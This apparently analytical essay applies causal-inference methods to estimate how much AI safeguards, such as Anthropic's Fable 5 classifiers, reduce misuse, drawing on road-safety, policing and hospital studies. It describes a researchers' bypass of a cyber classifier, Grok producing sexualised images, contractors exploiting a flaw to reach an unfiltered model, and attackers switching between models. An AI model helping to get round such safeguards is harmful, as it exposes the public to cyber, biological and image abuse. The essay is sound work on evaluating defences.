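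One of his checks doesn't require data from similar sites. Six local partnerships had records for the three years before the baseline period. Deaths and serious injuries rose from 757 in those earlier years to 910 in the baseline. If they had followed the national trend, they would have fallen to about 681, so about a quarter of the baseline figure was a temporary excess. An AI developer could do the same check by comparing the period of high harm with the months before it, if the model had been on sale for long enough.

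Even for speed cameras, the systematic review *Effectiveness of speed cameras in preventing road traffic collisions and related casualties* found no randomised trials, only 14 observational studies, most of them before-and-after comparisons.

### Two changes to Fable 5's classifiers

Anthropic changed the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 twice in the summer of 2026, making the cyber classifier stricter in June and the biology classifier more lenient in August.

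Anthropic announced the new cyber classifier on 30 June, after Amazon researchers had found a way past the old one. The new classifier blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic did not say how often the old classifier blocked the technique, so even the blocking rates cannot be compared. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both versions of the safeguards. According to Anthropic, it found both extraordinarily strong, but that finding does not show how much they differ.

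The 99% figure also applies to only one technique. If that technique accounted for a tenth of all successful misuse, blocking 99% of it would reduce the total by at most 9.9%, and by less if some of the people using it could switch to another.

Anthropic's announcement contains no counts of misuse before or after the change. A "before" count would have been little use anyway, because Fable had been public for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, and it came back with the new classifier. If Fable would produce two cyber cases in 65 days, as in the earlier example, we would expect about 0.09 cases in three days, which is too few for any safeguard to visibly reduce.

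The number of reported jailbreaks wouldn't be a good substitute measure. Along with the classifier, Anthropic announced a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock. So more people were looking for jailbreaks after the change, and the number of reports could rise even if the new classifier was much harder to beat.

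The biology update of 7 August, by contrast, loosened the safeguard. At launch, Fable blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic then rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should catch, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

This figure measures how much less often the safeguards interrupt users. It is weak evidence about misuse, which probably accounts for few of the fallbacks. Suppose there were 100,000 biology fallbacks a week before the update, 20 of them from people with bad intentions, and 15,000 a week afterwards. Fallbacks would fall by 85% whether the new classifier still caught all 20 or missed 10 of them. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate, and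 the announcement has no misuse counts for either period.

A change in who uses the model could also change the total number of fallbacks. If doctors and students start using Fable for biology once it stops turning them away, and the number of biology questions doubles, an 85% fall in the fallback rate means a 70% fall in the number of fallbacks.

Another safeguard changed between the two announcements. In June, requests that Fable's classifiers caught went to Claude Opus 4.8, and by August they went to Claude Opus 5. The fallback model affects how much help an attacker gets after being caught. As an invented example, suppose 5% of harmful requests get past Fable's classifiers and 40% of those succeed. The other 95% go to the fallback model, where 4% succeed with the older model and 8% with the newer one.

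```
older fallback model:   0.05 × 40%  +  0.95 × 4%  =  5.8%
newer fallback model:   0.05 × 40%  +  0.95 × 8%  =  9.6%
```

The attackers' success rate rises by about two thirds although the classifier hasn't changed. It could equally have fallen if the newer model were better at refusing. Either way, comparing biology misuse in June and August would combine the effects of the new classifier and the new fallback model.

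Road researchers can estimate changes in harm from indirect measures such as speed because they know how the two are related. Allsop cites the finding that the number of people killed or seriously injured varies with slightly more than the cube of average speed. At fixed urban sites, average speed fell by about 16%, which implies a fall in deaths and serious injuries of about 41% (0.84³ ≈ 0.59). Anthropic's announcements provide no similar way to convert blocks or fallbacks into harm.

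### The limits on Grok's image editing

Outsiders could count misuse of Grok, xAI's chatbot, because its account on the social network X posts its images publicly. They can't do this for Claude, whose conversations are private. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. X limited the feature in January 2026, and several groups counted images around that time. The episode shows what an outside before-and-after comparison can achieve, although the limits weren't a safeguard tier.

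Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count Grok's posts. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children.

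Both of those samples end before the main limits took effect. Of these groups, only AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published figures for both periods. For the earlier period, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images that Grok generated for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. A Google Gemini model labelled the images, and a manual check of 100 confirmed the proportions. People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53% of the images. The share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

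The share therefore fell by at least 81%. The number of such images probably fell further, because Conger and colleagues report that the first limits also greatly reduced the total. If the total had halved, for example, the number of such images would have fallen by at least 91%.

X had made more than one change by then. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that it restricted image generation to paying subscribers around 9 January. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) wrote in *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* on 14 January that Grok had reportedly stopped undressing people in photographs for both free and paying users. In a statement quoted by DW, X also mentioned blocking the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. These measures overlap in time, so we can't tell from the counts how much each contributed.

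The restriction to subscribers also raised verified users' share of the images from 22% to virtually all of them, which could in principle explain the result on its own. If 10% of verified users' images had always shown people in minimal attire, the figure for everyone else would have had to be about 65% to give an average of 53%. Such a large gap seems unlikely, and AI Forensics could test for it by publishing the share of verified users' December images that showed people in minimal attire.

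The surge might also have faded without any limits, as social media trends do. This resembles regression to the mean, because X acted near the peak. The objection is weaker against the AI Forensics figures than against a count of images, because a fading surge reduces the total without necessarily changing the mix. There is also direct evidence that the block worked, since Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after the change.

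But it still made images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. AI Forensics measured almost exactly the kind of clothing X had banned, so its figures may miss abuse that shifted to clothing just outside the ban. A better measure would count images that sexualise someone without consent, whatever the person is wearing.

The limits on X didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, often more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X. Months later, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, WIRED was still finding explicit fakes of famous women among Grok's public creations. Nobody knows how many of the people who made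 these images had come from X. The safeguards clearly reduced abuse on X, but their effect on abuse across Grok as a whole was smaller, perhaps much smaller.

### Difference-in-differences

A second model whose safeguards didn't change can show how much of the fall in harm would have happened anyway. This design is called difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in harm for one model with the change for another. In an invented example, the developer of model A tightens its safeguards and the developer of model B does not.

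| | Cases a month before | Cases a month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 60 | −50% |
| Model B | 100 | 80 | −20% |

Misuse of B fell by a fifth without new safeguards, perhaps because the police arrested a gang that used both models. If A would have followed the same trend, the calculation is:

```
expected cases on A without the change = 120 × 80/100 = 96
estimated cut = 1 − 60/96 = 37.5%
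```

The simple before-and-after comparison gives 50%, so it overstates the effect. The new estimate is less certain because it uses four noisy counts instead of two. If each count covers a single month and cases arise independently, the 95% confidence interval for the cut runs from 4% to 59%. The interval for the before-and-after comparison alone runs from 32% to 63%, but it is narrower only because it ignores drift.

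The design allows A and B to have different amounts of misuse. It requires only that they would have changed in the same way if the safeguards on both had stayed the same. This is the parallel-trends assumption. If Y(0) is the number of cases under the old safeguards, it says:

```
E[ Y(0) after − Y(0) before | A ]  =  E[ Y(0) after − Y(0) before | B ]
```

In this form, the assumption is that both models' case counts would have changed by the same number. B's count fell by 20, so A's would have fallen to 100, and the estimated cut is 40%. The 37.5% estimate assumes equal percentage changes instead. When the two models start from different levels, both assumptions can't be exactly right unless there is no trend. Assuming equal percentage changes usually makes more sense if one model has far more users than the other.

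Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift* that the standard assumption allows a hidden factor to differ between the groups only if its influence on the outcome doesn't change over time. Attackers' skill could easily violate this assumption. Suppose A has more skilled attackers than B, and in July someone publishes a jailbreak that only skilled people can use. Misuse of A would then rise more than misuse of B, and the comparison would underestimate the effect of A's new safeguards.

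Nobody can test the assumption directly, because A's trend under the old safeguards can't be observed after the change. Analysts usually check whether the two models moved together in the months before it. Similar earlier trends give the assumption some support, but they don't rule out a jailbreak that appears in the same month as the new safeguards.

Difference-in-differences also doesn't remove regression to the mean. Suppose 20 of A's 120 cases were due to chance, and the developer acted because of them. A's usual level was then 100, and a 20% decline would have taken it to 80. The true cut is from 80 to 60, which is 25% rather than the estimated 37.5%. Comparing A with B doesn't correct for this, because nobody selected B after a bad month.

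The comparison can also be with a harm that the safeguards don't target, as with the romance scams earlier, rather than with another model. An analyst with Anthropic's records could compare the changes in biology misuse and cyber misuse on Fable after 7 August. This would hold the model constant and control for general growth in its use. It would remove the influence of the new fallback model only if that model changed biology and cyber misuse by the same proportion.

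### When attackers move to the comparison model

The calculation above also assumes that A's new safeguards have no effect on B. Displacement of attackers from A to B violates this assumption. Suppose 10 of B's 80 later cases come from attackers who left A because of the new safeguards. Without those safeguards, B's count would have fallen to 70.

```
expected cases on A without the change = 120 × 70/100 = 84
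cases avoided on A = 84 − 60 = 24   (a cut of about 29%)
cases that moved to B = 10
cases avoided overall = 24 − 10 = 14
```

An analyst who doesn't know about the displacement would report a cut of 37.5% and 36 avoided cases. The real benefit is 14 avoided cases.

An intervention on A can also reduce harm on B. Criminologists use the term diffusion of benefit when crime falls in nearby places that an intervention didn't target. Anthropic shares intelligence on some of the attackers it catches with other companies, which might ban them as well. If B would have had 90 cases without this help, A would have had 108, so the cut on A is 44%. The total benefit is then 58 cases, 48 on A and 10 on B, and the simple calculation understates it.

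Research on ordinary crime suggests that displacement is less common than people expect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police, cites a 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers that found displacement in 26% of the instances researchers examined and diffusion in 27%. Where displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the gains. These figures cover only those instances, and CREST, a British research centre on security threats, notes that few evaluations focus on such side effects.

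Allsop says some drivers might have taken other routes to avoid speed cameras, which would move collisions elsewhere. But in West London, cameras seem to have reduced casualties across the wider road network as well as at the camera sites.

Displacement is probably more common for AI misuse, because a burglar who leaves a well-guarded street has to learn a new area, while an attacker may only have to open another model in a new browser tab. The closest evidence comes from websites that share sexual deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened after two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images without consent. A week later, a leading deepfake site called MrDeepfakes shut down.

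The researchers also looked at three other sites. For the 23 weeks after the events, they compared each deepfake section with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections that had followed a similar path beforehand. On one site, the deepfake section gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week relative to the control. On a second site, the section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, while two related sections showed no significant change. The "Adult Requests" board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, gained about 3,300 posts a week. In a random sample of 1,000 of its opening posts, 86% asked for deepfakes.

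Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mostly moved the activity elsewhere instead of suppressing it. This is plausible and has happened before, since MrDeepfakes itself launched a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. But the increases may be too large for displacement alone. Earlier researchers counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes. If these cover its seven-year life, the site averaged about 130 posts a week, far fewer than the 737 that the first site gained. Better image generators could have increased deepfake posting everywhere in 2025 without affecting other kinds of pornography, and that growth would appear in the synthetic control estimate as an effect of the law and the shutdown. On the first site, the increase also began in mid-March, before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to the enforcement of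 a British one.

Attackers who already use several AI models can switch between them with almost no effort. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes several cases that OpenAI found. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing software they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video generator. OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted an actor that Anthropic had also reported, so this actor had apparently used both ChatGPT and Claude.

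Some attackers may not know which model they are using. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, Google investigated Xanthorox, an underground toolkit for writing malware and phishing messages. Its sellers advertised it as their own private AI, but it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. If one of those companies tightened its safeguards, the sellers could send requests to another company's product, and misuse would move without the customers choosing to switch.

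These cases show that displacement would be easy, but they don't show that safeguards caused it. To measure it, companies would have to match attackers across their records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for the actor they had both caught. An analyst without such records could choose a comparison model that A's attackers are unlikely to want, such as a much weaker one. That reduces the risk of displacement to the comparison model but makes parallel trends less likely, because the two models probably have different attackers.

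## Natural experiments from government orders, faults and staggered access

Developers often change their safeguards when misuse looks bad, which undermines most before-and-after comparisons. A natural experiment avoids this problem by using a change in safeguards or access caused by outside events or accident rather than by the model's danger. Suppose a power failure switches off a model's classifiers for a week. Attackers didn't cause the failure and the developer didn't plan it, so any extra misuse that week is a fair measure of what the classifiers normally prevent.

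In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Neither event shows how much harm a safeguard tier prevents among the public, although both look like natural experiments on AI safeguards. Two older studies, on policing and newborn care, used natural experiments successfully and help explain why.

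### Conditions for a credible natural experiment

Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, set out the conditions that medical researchers use. They call the source of outside variation an instrument. A valid instrument has three properties:

- Relevance: it is associated with who gets the treatment. For AI, it must go along with a change in the safeguards or access that people get.
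- Independence: it shares no uncontrolled cause with the outcome. A government order that follows a wave of attacks fails this condition, even though it comes from outside the company.
- Exclusion: it affects the outcome only through the treatment. A classifier outage that also switches off the developer's logging fails if the outcome is recorded misuse, because the record changes along with the safeguards.

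Analysts can check relevance in the data, but they have to argue for independence and exclusion. Walker and colleagues warn that if the argument is wrong, the result can be more biased than one from an ordinary comparison that adjusts for known confounders.

### Terror alerts and crime in Washington

Cities with a lot of crime hire a lot of police, so simply comparing cities can suggest that police cause crime. In Marginal Revolution's *Terror Alerts, Police and Crime* (2005), the economist Alexander Tabarrok described the remedy of looking for times when police presence rose "for reasons that are random with respect to crime".

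Klick and Tabarrok (2005), in *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, studied policing under the colour-coded terror alerts that the US government introduced in March 2002. When the alert level rose to high, the police in Washington, D.C. sent out more patrols and switched on cameras around the National Mall. Officials raised the level because of terrorism, so car thefts and burglaries should not have influenced the timing.

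The study covers 506 days, with an average of 110 crimes a day. The alert level rose to high four times, for 5 to 31 days each time. On high-alert days, crime fell by about 7 a day, or 6.6%. In the police district that contains the National Mall, where most of the extra protection probably went, it fell by 2.6 a day from an average of 17.1, or about 15%. Crime also fell slightly in the other districts, though not by a statistically significant amount, so there is no sign that criminals moved across town.

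An alert might also have kept tourists away and left fewer people to rob, which would violate the exclusion condition. Klick and Tabarrok checked this using midday Metro ridership, which they took to be mostly tourists. Ridership fell from 116,000 to 113,000 on high-alert days, and after adjusting for it they still found about 6 fewer crimes a day. Burglary in the Mall district also fell by 15%, although burglars don't depend on tourists. People may report more crimes during an alert, but this detection bias would hide a fall in crime, and about 92% of car thefts are reported at any time because insurers require it.

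The alert level also rose and fell repeatedly. Almost any other event in the same month could explain a single drop in crime, but another cause of repeated drops would have to coincide with four separate alerts. Neither of the AI events below has this advantage.

The increase in policing is the weakest number in the study. The police would not confirm it, and the 50% figure comes from an unofficial remark about officers working two 12-hour shifts instead of three 8-hour ones. A 15% fall in crime divided by a 50% rise in police gives an elasticity of −0.3, meaning that 10% more police would cut crime by about 3%. If the real increase was only 25%, the elasticity is −0.6. This uncertainty affects any advice about how many officers to hire, but not the measured fall in crime on alert days.

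### Distance to hospital and the instrumental-variable ratio

Newborn intensive care has the same confounding as safeguard tiers. Mothers whose babies are at high risk tend to deliver at hospitals with high-level units, which can keep babies on ventilators and handle at least 50 premature births a year. According to *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Marginal Structural Mean Models for Time-Varying Treatment* (2020), unadjusted data make delivery at these hospitals look harmful. *Improving outcomes for very preterm babies in England* shows part of the reason in English data, where babies in the higher-level units were lighter and more often twins or triplets.

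In *Estimation of causal effects using instrumental variables with nonignorable missing covariates*, Yang, Lorch and Small (2014) used travel time as an instrument in a study of 189,991 premature births in Pennsylvania. They counted a mother as living near a high-level unit if reaching it took at most 10 minutes longer than reaching the nearest low-level one. Mothers tend to deliver close to home, so the instrument is relevant. Few expect a premature birth when they choose where to live, so independence is plausible. Most have time to reach either hospital, so the extra minutes shouldn't harm the baby directly.

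Independence still requires some adjustment, because high-level units tend to be in cities, and city mothers differ from rural ones. The researchers adjusted for the mother's education, the month when prenatal care began and the length of the pregnancy. Unlike matching, this approach did not require them to measure everything a doctor knew about the baby's risk, such as heart monitoring results.

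The simplest estimate is the Wald ratio. Let Z be 1 for mothers who live near a high-level unit and 0 for the others, D be 1 for delivery at such a unit, and Y be 1 if the baby dies:

```
effect = ( E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] ) / ( E[D | Z=1] − E[D | Z=0] )
```

Suppose 75% of the mothers who live near a high-level unit deliver there, compared with 35% of those who live far away, and that 17 and 20 babies per 1,000 die. These are invented numbers. The ratio is:

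```
effect = (17 − 20) / (0.75 − 0.35) = −7.5 deaths per 1,000
```

Living near the unit changed which hospital mothers used in only 400 of every 1,000 cases. If distance affects deaths only through the choice of hospital, all 3 avoided deaths were among those 400, a rate of 7.5 per 1,000.

The division also magnifies mistakes. If city life raises deaths by 1 per 1,000 for some unrelated reason, the estimate is off by 2.5 per 1,000. If distance had changed the hospital for only 5% of mothers, the same mistake would make the estimate off by 20 per 1,000. Before the terror-alert study, the economist Steven Levitt had a related problem when he used elections as an instrument to study policing. Cities employ more police in election years, but the increases were too small for a precise estimate. His results had seemed precise partly because of a programming error.

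An earlier analysis led by Lorch, published in 2012, used distance as an instrument to study 1.3 million births in three states. Delivery at a high-level unit appeared harmful in the raw data, but the instrumental-variable analysis found that it prevented 7.8 deaths per 1,000 in Pennsylvania (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 11.5), 2.7 in California (0.9 to 4.5) and 12.6 in Missouri (2.6 to 22.6). The benefit seems to vary a good deal between states, perhaps because they organise newborn care differently, so even a sound estimate from one place may not apply elsewhere.

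These estimates describe only the mothers whose choice of hospital depends on distance. If a doctor knows that a baby is in danger, the mother will probably travel to a high-level unit wherever she lives, so she doesn't affect the estimates. A similar study of AI would describe attackers who use a weakly protected model only when it is easy to reach, and would miss the most determined attackers, who would find one anyway.

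### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

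The 19-day suspension has some features of a good natural experiment. The government set the date, the models became unavailable almost at once, and no user could avoid the suspension by behaving well. An analyst could try to compare misuse before, during and after it.

But the suspension removed the whole model, while the safeguard effect is the difference in harm when the same model has different safeguards. Two invented cases show why this matters. In both, Fable with its actual safeguards adds 2 harms a month.

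| | Harms a month with weak safeguards | With actual safeguards | With the model withdrawn | What the suspension would show | True safeguard effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers want Fable badly | 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 fewer harms | −98 |
| Attackers have little use for Fable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 fewer harms | 0 |

Withdrawing the model has the same result in both cases, although the safeguards prevent 98 harms a month in one and none in the other. At best, the suspension could show how much harm a well-protected Fable adds. That number is useful to a government deciding whether to allow the model at all, but not to a developer deciding whether strict classifiers are worth their drawbacks.

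The suspension also has no clean baseline before or after it. It came only three days after launch, too soon for many attackers to have built Fable into their operations, and people trying out a new model don't behave like its settled users. When Fable returned, it had a stricter cyber classifier.

Analysts could instead check whether misuse of Anthropic's other models changed during the suspension. If attackers who wanted Fable switched to Opus, misuse of Opus should have risen in mid-June and fallen in July. The size of the rise would roughly measure attacker interest in Fable, which nobody has estimated. This would require daily or weekly counts, but Anthropic's September threat report describes selected cases. Even with those counts, there might be too few cases to detect a change. If Anthropic's other models normally have 10 serious cyber cases a week, or about 27 in 19 days, chance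 alone could move that total by 10 in either direction, so misuse would have to change by nearly 40% to stand out.

A narrower suspension would have been more informative because it would have left a control group. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, American users would have kept Fable while others lost it, and an analyst could have compared the change in misuse between the two groups over the same weeks. Attackers lie about where they are, which would have made the comparison less accurate.

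### How serious the bypass was

Independence is also in doubt, because the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the bypass was, which Anthropic and the government seem to have judged differently.

Anthropic says only briefly what happened on the government's side, which is that officials learned of the report and the order followed. It is easy to see why officials might have treated the report as serious. By Anthropic's own account, the model underneath Fable is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only Fable's safeguards keep the public from those abilities, and researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards by the third day after launch. Officials could not know that the next bypass would be equally limited.

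Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. It says the researchers got past the classifiers only for requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked on purpose, and did not reach the abilities that make the model dangerous. The work they got from the model was routine for people defending their own systems. Anthropic adds that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable by 30 June.

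Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the results is good evidence about what this bypass exposed, but much weaker evidence about what a different one might expose. As Anthropic points out, the industry also had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, so the government had no standard for when to act. Both sides could therefore have been reasonable, since the bypass may have added almost no danger and still have been a fair reason to worry about others.

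If Anthropic is right, the order's timing had little to do with real danger, which makes independence more plausible. If the government is right, the order came at an unusually dangerous time, and a later fall in harm could partly reflect the end of that danger. But on either view, the suspension removed the whole model three days after launch.

### Eleven months without biology classifiers

The other event is closer to the imaginary power failure, because it removed a safeguard and left the model in place. Anthropic disclosed it in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) relays the details. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. In May 2025, it first released models with classifiers that block biological weapons requests. From then until April 2026, a setting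 meant for internal use kept those classifiers from running on the contractors' conversations. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

The fault was not caused by a change in danger, so it satisfies independence better than the export-control order does. But the same setting also stopped the system from recording which conversations the classifiers would have flagged. A comparison of recorded flags would have shown none for the contractors, which could have made them look unusually well behaved. Anthropic had to rebuild the record by running Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had typed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report, specifies that this review covered the transcripts Anthropic had kept.

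Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic teams working on the same system had produced 757 of them, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people test the model by trying to get harmful answers, and 62 came from neither source. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

Zero cases among 50,000 people doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Let p be the chance that a person in this group misuses the model. The highest rate that is compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce no cases 5% of the time:

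```
(1 − p)^50,000 = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / 50,000 = 6 per 100,000
```

If Anthropic's review would have caught every case of misuse, it rules out rates above about 6 per 100,000 people. The limit rises to 12 if the review would have caught only half of the cases, and to 60 if it would have caught a tenth. If Anthropic misjudged five of the borderline conversations and they were misuse by five different people, the limit would be about 21 per 100,000 even with perfect detection. These limits also apply to how much misuse the classifiers could have prevented in this group, since a safeguard can't prevent more misuse than would occur without it.

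The number of people is the safer denominator. Dividing by the 133 million exchanges would give a much lower limit, about 2 per 100 million, but the exchanges are not independent chances to find an attacker, since one attacker might send hundreds of messages.

The red-teaming transcripts leave a larger gap. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got hired by one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have given them the access they needed. Requests for dangerous biology would look normal in that job, yet staff read only 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. If those came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, the sample would have had about a 5% chance of containing no real misuse even if 34 of the 378 were misuse. Reading all 378 would have closed this gap with little extra work.

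### Why the contractors' record does not carry over to the public

Vendors had vetted the contractors, although many vendors' checks could not have stopped even attackers with basic technical training. The contractors also had jobs, their employers knew who they were, and most of them presumably expected someone to look at their conversations, so they were probably less likely to misuse a model than anonymous members of the public.

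The contractors also had no reason to know that the classifiers were off. Someone who wanted help with a weapon had no reason to seek this work for that purpose, and a tempted contractor may have assumed that the filters would catch them. If Anthropic openly removed the classifiers from a public model, attackers would hear about it and start using the model. Choosing a lower safeguard tier usually means removing a safeguard publicly, as in that case, whereas the fault removed one without users knowing. An estimate based on the fault would therefore miss deterrence and displacement, which depend on what attackers believe.

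Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the fault increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasons that substantial help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. This is plausible for a beginner who needs guidance at every step. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, objects that an attacker may be stuck on one particular problem, which a single conversation could solve. If so, the fact that most conversations were short is less reassuring.

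Even if the limit did apply to everyone, it would also be too loose to be reassuring. For a public service with 100 million users, 6 per 100,000 would be 6,000 people. If one person in a million would seriously try to use a model to build a biological weapon, the expected number among 50,000 contractors would be 0.05, with a 95% chance of seeing none. We would therefore expect to find no cases however much the classifiers matter.

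The fault also shows that a model's tier label is an unreliable record of the safeguards that people actually met. An analyst who compared ASL-3 models with ASL-2 models over those eleven months might have counted the 133 million exchanges as protected, which would make the higher tier's safeguards look weaker than they are. Anthropic wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar faults it doesn't know about, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

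Another fault on the same platforms had much less value as a natural experiment. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. The key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview without blocking biology classifiers for about two weeks. They had sought out this access, so comparing them with ordinary contractors would mostly measure the difference between people who break rules and people who don't.

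### Staggered access across platforms, regions and user groups

Developers rarely release a model to everyone on the same day. If the order of release is unrelated to expected harm, groups that are still waiting can serve as a comparison for groups that already have the model. When Fable returned on 1 July, for example, it went first to Anthropic's own apps and developer platform, while customers on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it. How long they waited probably depended more on engineering work than on expected harm.

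However, like the suspension, this design measures the effect of access to Fable with its safeguards in place. It also works only if people don't switch platforms to get access sooner. A business may wait for its usual cloud provider to offer Fable, but an attacker can open an account on Anthropic's own platform the same day.

Groups that gain access must also be compared only with groups still waiting for it. Suppose attackers take time to learn a new model, so a region has 10 cases in its first month of access and 20 in its second.

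| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, access from month 1 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Region B, access from month 2 | 0 | 10 | +10 |

The release in B caused all 10 of the additional misuse cases there, but an analyst who uses A as the comparison would find no effect, since cases also rose by 10 in A. Region A is a bad comparison because the effect of its own release was still growing. A third region that had not yet received the model would give the right answer.

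Geography is another source of confounding. Walker and colleagues point out that location is often related to other causes of the outcome, such as wealth. Developers may also release a model last, or never, in the countries whose users worry them most. The order of release then depends on expected harm, and attackers in those countries have a strong reason to use resellers, who hide where requests come from.

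A staggered change in safeguards would be more useful than a staggered release, because every group would have the same model throughout. Faults sometimes produce such a change. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic protects Fable against distillation by having Haiku 4.5 shorten and paraphrase some of the text Fable writes between steps of a task. For a few days after launch, a bug weakened this protection on one platform. An analyst could compare attempts to copy Fable there with attempts on the other platforms over the same days, much as Klick and Tabarrok compared the National Mall with other districts. But the suspension came almost at once, and Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, so there may have been very little to compare.

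Trusted access is a poor source of natural experiments because developers choose the users for their low risk. Anthropic examines whether an organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps its information secure before exempting it from the classifiers. Each criterion also predicts how much harm the organisation is likely to cause.

Reviewers could still provide an instrument. Walker and colleagues describe a similar method in medicine, which uses differences in which drugs doctors prefer. Suppose a developer assigns applications to reviewers at random. Strict reviewers approve 30% of applicants, lenient reviewers approve 50%, and the two groups of applicants later produce 1.0 and 1.4 cases of misuse per 1,000. The Wald ratio is 0.4 / 0.2, or 2 extra cases for every 1,000 applicants who got access only because their reviewer was lenient. A developer deciding whether to loosen its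 vetting would want to know about these borderline applicants. But programmes with a few hundred users are too small for this method. Even if each type of reviewer handled 500 applications, the expected numbers of cases would be 0.5 and 0.7, which are too small to tell apart.

### Comparisons just above and below a threshold

If a university gives scholarships to everyone who scores at least 70 in an exam, students with 69 and 71 are nearly the same except that some got the money. Comparing them is known as a regression discontinuity design. Developers also have thresholds, so it is tempting to compare models just above one with models just below it:

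```
effect = harm just above the threshold − harm just below it
```

This design requires a fixed numerical threshold to decide the tier, and in the closest case it didn't. In the bioweapon planning trial, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored below Anthropic's threshold, but only Opus 4 got the stronger protections. A comparison around that threshold would have no models above it. Judging uncertain cases cautiously makes sense for safety, but it removes the luck that makes the students with 69 and 71 comparable.

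Developers can also change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A model could therefore be above the threshold in one year's data and below it in the next without having changed. thezvi expects developers to keep adjusting a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even if it technically has not. If he is right, a model's tier reflects the harm its developer expects, which is the confounder the design is supposed to remove.

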